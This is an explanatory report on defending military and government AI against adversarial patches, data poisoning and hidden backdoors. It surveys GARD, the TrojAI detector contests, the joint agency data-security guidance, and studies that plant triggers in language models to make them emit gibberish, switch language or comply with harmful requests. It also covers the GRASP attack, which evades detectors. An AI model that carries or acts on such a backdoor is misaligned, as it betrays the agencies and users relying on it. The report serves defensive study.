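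The last condition is a problem for aerial images, where the target is small. A square patch covering 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. At the 5.6 centimetres per pixel that Shrestha and colleagues used, this is 1.8 metres on the ground, roughly the width of a car. The masks have to be somewhat larger than the patch, so a mask that covers a patch on a car's roof may also cover much of the car.

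PatchCleanser also only labels whole images, whereas a drone's detector has to find objects within them. ObjectSeeker, a 2023 method from the same research group, adapts masking to detectors. It blanks out everything on one side of a line, runs the detector on what remains, repeats this for many lines and combines the resulting bounding boxes. Its certified guarantee covers patches that hide objects, but not patches that create false detections.

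Other defences try to find the patch, often by its unnatural texture, and remove it. They usually offer no guarantee. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 patch defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, and traced some failures to patches with natural-looking patterns. A military version of such a patch could avoid suspicion by resembling camouflage netting or painted markings. Retraining mainstream defences on the paper's collection of patched images improved them by 15% on average.

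### Comparing sensors

A printed pattern on a truck barely changes the truck's shape or the heat of its engine. Thermal cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, may therefore still show a truck that an ordinary camera misses.

To check whether sensors agree, engineers first align them so that each point in the thermal or lidar data corresponds to a known place in the camera image. A separate model detects objects in each sensor's data. Software then matches the detections, for example by how much their bounding boxes overlap, and raises an alarm if one sensor shows a vehicle where another shows nothing. An analyst can look at the raw data after an alarm.

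Checking sensors against each other differs from sensor fusion, in which a single network combines the data from all sensors and gives one answer. Fusion can improve accuracy when there is no attack, but it may hide the disagreement between sensors that would have revealed one, and a corrupted camera image can make the combined answer wrong.

Sensor readings can also conflict without an attack. A truck with a cold engine may barely show up in a thermal image, fog scatters laser pulses, and lidar returns become sparse at long range. A strict check for agreement between sensors will therefore produce many false alarms, which operators may learn to ignore, but loosening the check makes an attack easier to hide.

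An attacker can also target several sensors at once by changing something they all measure. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) changed the shape of ordinary objects such as traffic cones, because shape affects both the camera image and the laser returns. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against the self-driving systems tested, and tests with 3D-printed versions of some objects confirmed that real sensors were vulnerable. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presented a patch whose outline disrupts both ordinary and thermal images. The patch hid pedestrians from two common detectors about 70% of the time.

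Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, from a DARPA-funded testbed, show how much a second sensor helped in simulation. On overhead scenes, an adversarial patch cut the mean average precision of a camera-only detector from 0.65 to 0.05, while a detector with both a camera and a depth sensor fell from 0.66 to 0.14. On street scenes, both detectors lost nearly the same amount, falling from 0.79 to 0.38 with the camera alone and from 0.90 to 0.50 with both sensors. The attacker had the advantage of being able to shift depth readings by up to 3 metres, and the detector fused the two sensors' data rather than checking them for consistency. Still, the results suggest that adding a sensor does not protect a system if the attacker has planned for it.

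### Why filters failed

Many early defences filtered the image before it reached the model. They compressed it, blurred it, reduced the number of colours or rebuilt it with a second model in an attempt to destroy the attacker's delicate pattern. These filters often looked excellent in their developers' tests because the attacks in those tests were not designed to counter them.

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the result unchanged. The gradient through the compression step is then zero, and an attack that relies on the gradient can't find the changes that would fool the model. The model may still be easy to fool with a different attack.

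Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a simple way round defences that filter images. The attacker runs the image through the real filter to get the model's answer, but calculates the gradient as if the filter did nothing. This works because a filtered image has to look much like the original for the model to recognise it. If the filter makes random changes, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Seven of nine defences from a single conference depended on obstructing the gradient, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated all 13 defences they studied, even though most of the developers had tried to test against adaptive attacks.

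Other defences besides filters also have inflated scores. On RobustBench, three training methods from 2019 and 2020 get fewer than 0.3% of attacked images right. A 2021 defence scored 71% against AutoAttack, but only 64% against adversarial images transferred from its underlying model. The top of the RobustBench table has also changed because of an inflated score. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside a trained network, scored 75.3% against AutoAttack but only 73.1% against an adaptive attack, slightly below the model it was meant to improve. Bunzel still lists it as the most robust model, using the 75.3% figure.

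RobustBench generally excludes defences that use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each input, since these often obstruct attacks without making the model much more robust. It makes an exception for defences with a provable guarantee. It also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, because developers could otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

A sound evaluation has to attack the complete system, including the filter, the model and any alarm, and assume that the attacker knows how they all work. Testers should combine attacks that use gradients with attacks that use only the model's outputs. If the output-only attacks do better, something is probably obstructing the gradients, because an attacker with more information should never do worse. Testers can also let the attacker make larger and larger changes to the input. Accuracy should eventually fall to zero, and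 if it doesn't, the attack is broken. Someone other than the developer should do the testing, and the results should include accuracy on clean images and the resources needed to run the defence.

### GARD's attempt at a general defence

DARPA set up its GARD programme in 2019 because defences kept failing in this way. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described existing defences as reactive and effective only against particular attacks. It described adversarial training as promising but slow, and useless against types of change that the engineers had not trained for. Over four years, researchers were to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, build defences against broad classes of attack, and create a testbed with realistic scenarios.

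The programme was basic research and excluded military systems and data, theft of models and data, and defences that only detect attacks. Researchers could use published attacks but not invent new ones, a rule that was hard to reconcile with the need for adaptive testing. DARPA partly relaxed it by letting the testbed team adapt published attacks to each scenario.

DARPA measured success by the share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers:

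(M − P) / (N − P),

where N is accuracy without an attack, P is accuracy under attack without a defence, and M is accuracy under attack with the new defence. For images, the target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. A second measure, (M − P) / (B − P), compared the new defence with an existing one whose accuracy under attack was B. Its targets for images were 1.3, 2 and 3.

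DARPA has released the tools from its GARD programme to the public (DARPA, 2021). One of them, Armory, runs a defence against a set of attacks under repeatable conditions. It draws on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of ready-made attacks and defences for evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. IBM created the library before GARD, and Bruce Draper, the programme's manager, said that GARD "made it better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The APRICOT dataset contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, so researchers can test detectors on physical patches without printing their own. Google contributed a set of deliberately broken defences so that developers could practise finding the faults.

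Armory's public results mostly show how poorly the baselines performed. In the *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, which tested patches in 100 images, the strongest attack succeeded 99% of the time, with or without the baseline defence. The tracking results below come from the *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* and the *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*. All scores below run from 0 to 1, and each tracking test used 20 simulated scenes or videos.

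| Task | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, baseline defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead detection, camera | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Overhead detection, camera and depth | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Tracking several objects | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Tracking one object | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

In the camera-only detection test and the multi-object tracking test, the baseline defence was JPEG compression, which made the results worse. Compression lowered the multi-object tracker's score from 0.55 to 0.42 even without an attack. These two tests also used the weaker of two patch attacks. Armory has no defended results for the stronger one because its version of JPEG compression did not let gradients through, though an adaptive attack could have worked around the missing gradients. In the test with camera and depth data, the baseline defence recovered about 4% of the lost accuracy,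 compared with GARD's first-phase target of 30%.

These scores are for the defences that GARD's researchers had to beat, so they are little evidence of how good the new ones were. The CIFAR-10 leaderboard gives a rough idea of how ambitious the targets were. Its best model recovers 73.7 of the 94.8 points that an ordinary model loses. That is 0.78 on DARPA's first measure, which would pass the second-phase target but not the third. Compared with the 2017 model, the kind of baseline DARPA had in mind, it scores 1.7 on the second measure. Even a perfect defence would score only about 2.2, so the final target of 3 was out of reach on this test. GARD's own scenarios were different, and many were harder.

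When DARPA handed GARD's tools to the CDAO in 2024, budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) still described current defences as "brittle", partly because of weak testing. The original Armory software is now obsolete, but its developers have turned it into Armory-library, a package that anyone can use to test their own models.

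## How can training data be protected from poisoning?

Adversarial training and masking only help if the model learned from clean data. An opponent who has planted examples in the training data may be able to make the model fail in ways that no defence at the sensor will catch. Armed forces and agencies can make poisoning harder by recording where their data came from, limiting who can change it, filtering out odd examples and testing the finished model on data they trust. These measures work fairly well against crude poisoning and tampering with stored files, but much less well against backdoors, which need few planted examples and do not show up in ordinary tests.

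### How a few examples change a model

Each training example pushes the weights towards its own label, so an attacker who only mislabels pictures has to overcome the effect of all the correct labels. Suppose 10% of the tank pictures in a dataset are labelled "lorry", and the model cannot distinguish them from the rest. It minimises its loss by assigning about 10% confidence to "lorry" and 90% to "tank", so it still outputs "tank". To change that output, the attacker would have to mislabel more than half of the tank pictures, and someone would probably notice.

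A trigger removes the competition. Take a very simple model whose score is a weighted sum of the input's features. One feature, t, is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. After each example, the training software changes the weight on that feature by

−η × g × t,

where η is a small step size and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the total score. In a clean example t is 0, so the weight doesn't change. An army could add a million clean examples and this weight would stay exactly where the poisoned ones had left it. Deep networks use the same weights for many features, so clean examples can gradually weaken a backdoor there. Still, the calculation suggests why the number of poisoned examples might matter more than their share of the data.

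### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested data poisoning on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would mean planting an enormous amount of text.

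The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, or 260 billion tokens for the largest, and trained additional models of the two smallest sizes on half or twice as much text. To try to make the models write gibberish after a trigger but behave normally otherwise, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens.

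The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of more than 50 meant the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight one, but they worked about equally well on both.

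Smaller experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after the trigger. In another, they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a small, specialised dataset) to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. The fine-tuning result matters for government because agencies that buy a general model often fine-tune it on their own documents.

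The study doesn't show that 250 web pages would be enough to compromise a commercial chatbot. Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the dataset, whereas a real attacker has to get the developer to collect them and then get them past any filtering. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later safety training that commercial models receive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The trade news site ExecutiveGov reported that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size", but the largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, and many current models are far larger.

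Gibberish is also a fairly harmless result. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without further training. An opponent would probably prefer something subtler, such as a model that leaves one unit out of its summaries. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more poisoned examples.

The TNO experiment on vehicle images may not contradict their finding. A backdoor worked there only after the researchers had poisoned a substantial portion of the data, but in a small dataset that may be just a few hundred pictures. Military programmes with small datasets should probably judge their risk by the number of poisoned examples rather than the percentage.

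### Where poisoned data gets in

The public web is the easiest place to plant examples. In joint guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published in May, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain say an attacker can often buy enough expired domains to poison a large image dataset for about $1,000, and sometimes for as little as $60. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so an attacker can make false edits just before a snapshot, leaving editors too little time to correct them. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. According to Souly and colleagues, that would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a dataset widely used to train language models. This is well over a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up of the training data for their largest models.

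Poisoned web data is a risk to armed forces even if they never download a web dataset themselves. ExecutiveGov notes that the DoD gives its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil. Developers train such models partly on public web data, so the DoD has to rely on the developers to keep that data clean.

Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside firms, and Souly and colleagues point out that an opponent could also poison this data by infiltrating one of these firms. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack much less than that of poisoning web data. A labeller works on a small, carefully chosen dataset, so a few hundred bad examples would have a large effect.

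An opponent can also stage scenes for an army's cameras to poison the footage that the army collects for retraining. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, an article from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, warns that surveillance models trained on contaminated terrain data might misread features of a battlefield. It treats poisoning as a weapon the United States might use as well as face.

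Finally, some systems look up information while they run. A decision-support system might combine satellite images and intercepted messages with news reports and shipping records before it advises a commander. False material in those sources can produce the same wrong answer as poisoning, though it isn't poisoning in the strict sense because it doesn't change the model's weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how adding commercial and open-source data makes these systems more useful to armed forces but also gives an opponent more places to plant falsehoods.

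The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, seems to be a real attempt to poison chatbots' training data. ExecutiveGov cites a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* describing a coordinated effort to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up research by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite websites associated with the network. These citations show that the network's material reaches some answers, but not that any model learned from it in training. Many chatbots search the web before they reply, and a chatbot can cite a page to reject its claims.

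A false answer can spread far in a military system even when nobody has planted anything. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report, circulated in spring 2026 during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's story. An analyst in US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intercepts and open-source material, including details from the ship's cargo list. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to write up the findings. Aircraft were already in the air and troops were preparing to board when officials re-examined the intelligence and found the mistake.

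The story relies on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the intelligence responded to CNN. Accounts differ on some points. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst rather than the chatbot. Homeland Security News Wire says the cargo was supposedly going to Iran, which the other accounts don't support.

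None of them mentions an attack, so the case is evidence of how an error can spread, not of poisoning. But an opponent who wanted to provoke such a boarding could try to plant a false cargo list or false posts about a ship. Having someone check the original intelligence before anyone acts on the summary would help against both errors and poisoning.

### What the joint guidance would stop

The US National Security Agency's AI security centre wrote the joint guidance with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the three allied cybersecurity centres. The NSA (2025) announced it as best practice for the data that organisations use to train and operate AI systems. The intended readers include defence contractors and the owners of national security systems. The guidance lists ten general practices. Several of them, such as encryption and secure deletion, mainly keep data secret.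 The advice that bears most directly on poisoning is as follows, with an assessment of each measure in the last column:

| Attack | What the agencies advise | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying an expired domain and swapping the pictures on it | Curators publish a hash of every file, and users discard downloads that don't match | Yes, if the curators computed the hashes before the swap |
| Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot | Wikipedia randomises the order of its snapshots, or freezes pages until editors have reviewed them | Only against edits that a reviewer would recognise as false |
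| Planting pages for a web crawler to find | Users accept an item only if it appears on many websites | Only against an attacker with few websites |
| Altering data in storage | Owners keep signed records and check them before every training run | Yes, unless the attacker can sign changes |
| Supplying a model trained on poisoned data | Buyers ask the supplier to certify that the data contained nothing known to be compromised | Only against problems that the supplier has found |

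The Pravda network shows a weakness in the advice to look for agreement among websites, because an opponent who runs many sites can make them agree. The agencies admit that filtering web data is "a best-effort endeavor", and they advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now. This advice is sound but hard for armed forces to follow when they have few images of their own.

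### Hashes, signatures and access

A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file. Changing a single pixel in an image gives a completely different hash, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature ties the hash to a person or organisation. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

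The agencies want data owners to sign the original dataset and anyone who later changes it to sign their changes. The signed data and changes go into a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. If engineers crop or resize a picture and plan to keep the result, they store it as a new entry and leave the original unchanged. Before each training run, they verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, they abort the run and audit the whole database.

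A matching hash proves that a file hasn't changed since the curator computed the hash, so it can't reveal that the file was already bad. If an opponent stages a scene for a drone's camera, the footage will be genuine and its signature valid. Hash checks also reject some harmless data, because a website that recompresses its pictures changes their hashes.

Good provenance records are probably at least as useful after an attack as before one. If an army learns that a contractor was working for an opponent, it can look up every label the contractor added or changed, remove those examples and retrain the model. Without those records, it may have to discard the entire dataset.

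Access control reduces the number of people who can change the training data. It does little to stop a malicious labeller, who needs that access to do the job. An agency can give each picture to two labellers who don't know each other and investigate when they disagree. This would catch a single bad labeller but not a clean-label attack, where the labels are correct. It roughly doubles the cost of labelling.

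### Filters and held-out tests

Engineers can also search the data for poisoned examples. A typical filter uses a model to turn each example into a list of numbers, groups the examples by label and flags any that lie far from the rest of their group. A picture of a tank labelled "lorry" will often stand out, as will a page of random tokens.

Filters have to be very good to stop a backdoor. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' study averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest models' 260 billion training tokens equal about 155 million documents of that length. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000 clean documents. Web text is plentiful, so a developer could delete everything it flagged, but the filter would still have to catch 150 of the 250 poisoned documents to leave only 100, the number at which the attack failed, and an attacker who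 expected filtering could plant a thousand.

Deleting unusual examples does more harm to a military dataset, because its rare examples may be the most valuable. The first ten photographs of a new enemy vehicle will look like outliers to any filter. Attackers can also make poisoned examples look normal. The agencies warn of subtle edits, such as hidden watermarks, that look fine to human reviewers but affect what a model learns. Souly and colleagues describe work in which researchers made a model learn responses to particular prompts without putting those prompts in the training data, so a filter had no trigger to find.

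The joint guidance also suggests adding clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. This may help against plain mislabelling, where correct examples compete with false ones, but results that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest it does very little against backdoors.

After training, engineers can measure the model's accuracy on a held-out test set, which is data it was never trained on. This will usually reveal poisoning that does broad damage. ExecutiveGov cites an 11% drop in accuracy after an attacker poisoned 3% of the data. It doesn't give details of the model or the task, but any adequate test would detect a drop that large. Engineers should collect and label the test set separately from the training data. If the same dishonest contractor labelled both, the model will score well for repeating the contractor's errors.

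A held-out test set is nearly useless for detecting a backdoor unless it contains the trigger. The models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned behaved normally without the trigger, even when given a closely similar phrase. Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger requires other methods that examine the finished model itself.

Monitoring a model in service can also miss poisoning. The agencies' rule of thumb is that slow changes in the data or the model's performance are probably ordinary drift (the world has changed since training), while an abrupt change suggests an attack. But a patient opponent can make changes slowly, and a backdoor causes no change to detect until someone uses it.

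### Certified voting

One kind of defence limits the damage even if the poison gets through. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed training many models on separate slices of the data and letting them vote. With 1,001 models, it works like this:

1. Software computes a hash of each training example and uses it to assign the example to one of 1,001 slices.
2. Engineers train one model on each slice, with a fixed procedure that always produces the same model from the same slice.
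3. For each new input, every model votes for a label, and the label with the most votes wins. A rule set in advance breaks ties.

An inserted example goes into only one slice, so it can change only one model and therefore only one vote. At worst, it takes a vote from the winning label and gives it to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. If the winner has A votes and the runner-up has B, then m inserted examples can't change the result as long as

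A − m > B + m, or m < (A − B)/2.

Suppose 600 models vote "tank" and 401 vote "lorry". Each inserted example can switch at most one model's vote, which would reduce the lead of 199 by two. After 99 switches, "tank" would still win by 501 to 500, but a hundredth could reverse the result. This guarantee holds whatever the inserted examples contain. Changing an existing example counts as removing one and inserting another, which may affect two slices, so the same vote is safe against only 49 altered examples.

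*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the method also works against backdoors, provided that the trigger can't fool models trained on clean data. A trigger that can fool them is an adversarial patch, and the defender needs protection against evasion instead.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model learns from only about a thousandth of it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so splitting them 1,001 ways leaves about 50 per model, or five for each of the ten categories. Voting makes up for some of the individual models' mistakes, but the group will still usually be less accurate than one model trained on everything. Using fewer slices reduces accuracy less but gives a weaker guarantee.

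The amount of protection depends on the task. On handwritten digits, which a model can learn from few examples, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images, but on CIFAR-10 they could do so against only nine. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies about 95% of clean test images correctly, far more than the half covered by this guarantee.

By a rough calculation, an army with a small dataset of 5,000 images could train ten models if each needed at least 500 images to be usable. Even a unanimous vote would then be safe against only four inserted images, or five if the tie-breaking rule favoured the right answer.

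*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the method's guarantee by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. There may not be much room for further improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproven conjecture, that both the original method and this version come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if they use the learning method that needs the least data.

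Voting is also impractical for large language models. Protecting against 250 inserted documents would take at least 501 models, all in agreement, and developers can't afford to train hundreds of large models or run them all for every question. A small drone couldn't realistically run 1,001 detectors on each video frame either. The method suits simpler tasks with plenty of data and time, such as sorting malware or checking benefit claims for fraud.

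Engineers can also lose the guarantee by accident if they save time by starting all 1,001 models from the same pretrained model, because a backdoor in that model can affect every vote. The joint guidance recommends combining several distinct models so that poisoned data affects only some of them, but this works only if the models learn from different data. Models trained on the same poisoned dataset may all learn the same backdoor and agree on the wrong answer.

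## Can a hidden backdoor be found in a finished model?

Filtering and voting require the training data, which the buyer of a finished model usually doesn't have. Even clean training data doesn't rule out a backdoor, because researchers have planted them in language models by editing the weights directly, using 15 examples and poisoned copies of them. The buyer can still run detectors on the model itself, though none can prove that it is clean. Detectors work well when the backdoor resembles known ones, but much less well when the trigger is a topic or a tone instead of a fixed pattern.

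Much of the public evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains why TrojAI concentrated on finished models. Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories, or adapt a model that someone else trained, and can see little or none of the original training data.

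### How TrojAI tested detectors

The programme ran as a series of contests, each covering one type of task. For each round, testers at NIST and its partners trained a set of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. They made 19,264 models, from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion weights. The triggers also varied. In one simulation, a wheeled robot normally drove towards a target while avoiding an obstacle, but it headed for the obstacle if other moving objects flanked or tailed it in a certain way.

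The testers published some of the models, labelled clean or backdoored, so that research teams could build detectors. They kept the rest hidden for testing, since teams with access to them could have looked for the triggers by hand. Each team submitted a program that took a model and returned the probability that it contained a backdoor. NIST ran the program on machines with no network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter. Later rounds gave teams fewer labelled examples, sometimes only one clean model and one backdoored model.

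The programme's main measure became the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of the backdoor in the model's weights without running the model on any input. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label every picture "lorry". The last layer then has to map a much wider range of features to "lorry" than to any other label. A team at the University of California, San Diego found that the weights leading to the target class therefore tend to have an unusually large sum, which a simple outlier test can detect.

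Most of the TrojAI methods learned what to look for from examples. One of the simpler ones worked like this:

1. Gather models of the same design, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. Subtract the weights of a reference model from each of them and put the results on a common scale.
3. Find the 25 blocks of weights that best separate the clean models from the backdoored ones, and keep the 1,000 most informative weights within them.
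4. Train a classifier that turns those 1,000 numbers into a probability.
5. Do the same subtraction and scaling for the suspect model, and run the classifier on it.

The subtraction is most useful when all the models started from the same pretrained model, because it leaves only what later training changed. An agency that knows which public model its supplier started from can make this comparison itself. Researchers are still developing the idea. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), for example, looks for backdoors by comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

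Models trained from scratch are harder to compare. The neurons in a layer can be in any order without affecting the output, so the five-hundredth weight in one model may have nothing to do with the five-hundredth in another. Sorting the weights by size partly solves this, and it raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set of digit classifiers. But sorting also discards the weights' positions, and it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 on one group of image models that probably started from the same weights.

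Weight analysis is fast once the detector has been trained. One method checked every model in a malware round in about ten minutes. But the detector has to learn from example models, which someone must supply. NIST's simpler image classifiers took 5 to 10 hours each to train on a high-end processor, so a reference set of 300 would take 1,500 to 3,000 processor hours. Detection also tends to get harder as models grow, because the backdoor can consist of many tiny changes spread over more weights. The result is only a probability, so the agency has no trigger to test and nothing to show the supplier.

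### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the examiner needs the weights and some clean images, but no examples of backdoored models. The examiner picks a class t, such as "lorry", and looks for a mask m and a pattern p that

minimise the average, over the clean images x, of L((1 − m)x + mp, t), plus λ × Σ mᵢ.

The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where it is 0, the original pixel stays, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces it. L is the loss, measured against "lorry" instead of the correct label, so the first term is low when the model classifies every altered image as a lorry. The second term penalizes larger masks, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

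The software starts with a random mask and pattern, applies them to the images and runs the model. It then uses the gradient to adjust both, keeping the model's weights fixed. It repeats this until the model classifies nearly every image as a lorry and the mask has stopped shrinking. Then it does the same for the next class.

Making a clean model classify every picture as a lorry should take a fairly large patch. If the model has a backdoor, the patch needed for the attacker's target class is much smaller than the patches for the other classes. Suppose a model has ten classes and the median patch covers 110 pixels. The median gap between a patch's size and 110 is 10 pixels, but the "lorry" patch covers only 12 pixels, a gap of 98. Neural Cleanse, the method that made this approach popular, divides 98 by 1.48 times the median gap to get a score of 6.6, and treats any score above 2 as suspicious.

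The search is slow because it has to cover every class. It takes even longer if the trigger affects only one kind of object, such as tanks, because the examiner then has to try every pair of true class and target class. A model with 100 classes has 9,900 such pairs. A team led by Purdue University reduced the work by running each search briefly, then spending most of the effort on the masks that were shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

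Object detectors are even harder to scan, because the search must also cover the many boxes a detector considers in each image. One round allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed about 50 hours. The Purdue team's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes and pairs early.

Text poses a different problem because software can't change a word by small amounts, as it can a pixel's brightness. The Purdue team therefore replaced the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. These probabilities can be adjusted smoothly using the gradient, and words that end up with high values are candidates for the trigger. On 3,839 language classifiers, this method achieved an AUC of about 0.9.

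The method relies on the trigger being small and always looking much the same. It can fail when the trigger is a photo filter that shifts the colours of the whole picture, although some later methods can handle filters. An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade the search. Researchers in the programme built an attack called GRASP that changes how the model responds near the trigger, so that the gradient no longer leads towards it. The backdoor still worked, and detectors that relied on gradients missed it. As with defences against evasion, a high score against ordinary attacks is weak evidence that a detector will work against an opponent who knows the agency uses it.

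### Scores and what lies behind them

The table below gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each approach in selected rounds. The right-hand column includes a few methods that analyze a model's responses without fully reconstructing a trigger.

| Task and round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | not given | 0.91 |
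| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | not given | 0.95 |
| Mixed language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Steering through a maze, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
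| Large language models, April 2024 | not given | 1.00 |

The best results across several teams and settings overstate how well both approaches perform, and neither is best in every case. Weight analysis performed much worse in the second object detection round, which used more varied models and datasets than the first. Both approaches did poorly in the network traffic round.

A detector can also do well by learning the peculiarities of one contest. Detectors from the August 2020 round did badly when testers ran them on models from February 2021, although both rounds were about classifying images. One team's early entries in the February round scored very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The Purdue-led team's later detectors transferred better to other rounds. The testers found no sign that teams had learned the hidden test models through repeated submissions, since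 scores on a further hidden set were about as good.

The teams had to do a lot of extra work to move to a new kind of task. Even within one task, the contests covered only a small fraction of what an attacker could do. The February 2021 round allowed about 900 million combinations of settings, but the testers analyzed around 300 models to see which were hard to judge.

False alarms were a major problem throughout. Some came from badly trained models that made many mistakes. Others came from what the programme called "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up without an attacker. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Trigger inversion can find a pattern that exploits this just as it finds a planted trigger. The testers trained their models to resist adversarial examples, which made these weaknesses less common but did not eliminate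 them.

Ex-Ray, one of the Purdue team's tools, tries to distinguish planted backdoors from natural weaknesses. It finds the internal features that normally distinguish two classes and checks whether the suspected trigger uses mostly the same ones. If it does, Ex-Ray treats the weakness as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of existing detectors by 2% to 41%. An army would want to know about both, since an opponent could exploit either, but only a planted backdoor is a reason to suspect the supplier.

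### Removing the backdoor

Throwing away an expensive model on the strength of an alarm is wasteful, so in its later years TrojAI also tested ways to repair models. It scored them on

fidelity = (A − A′)/A × (C′/C),

where A and A′ are the trigger's success rates before and after the repair, and C and C′ are the model's accuracy on clean inputs before and after. If a repair cuts the trigger's success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

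Defenders can repair a model by pruning neurons that seem to serve only the backdoor. Another method, called selective amnesia, trains the model on randomly labelled examples until it can no longer perform its proper task and the backdoor no longer works, then retrains it on the proper task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Defenders can also leave the weights unchanged and reject or correct suspicious inputs while the model is running.

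On image classifiers, a simple pruning method scored 0.52 and left the trigger working 24% of the time. The research institute SRI's method, which corrects the network's internal signals, reduced the trigger's success rate to 7% and scored 0.94 or 0.97 (the final report gives both figures). But SRI had trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, with examples of their triggers. An agency facing an unfamiliar backdoor would not have such examples.

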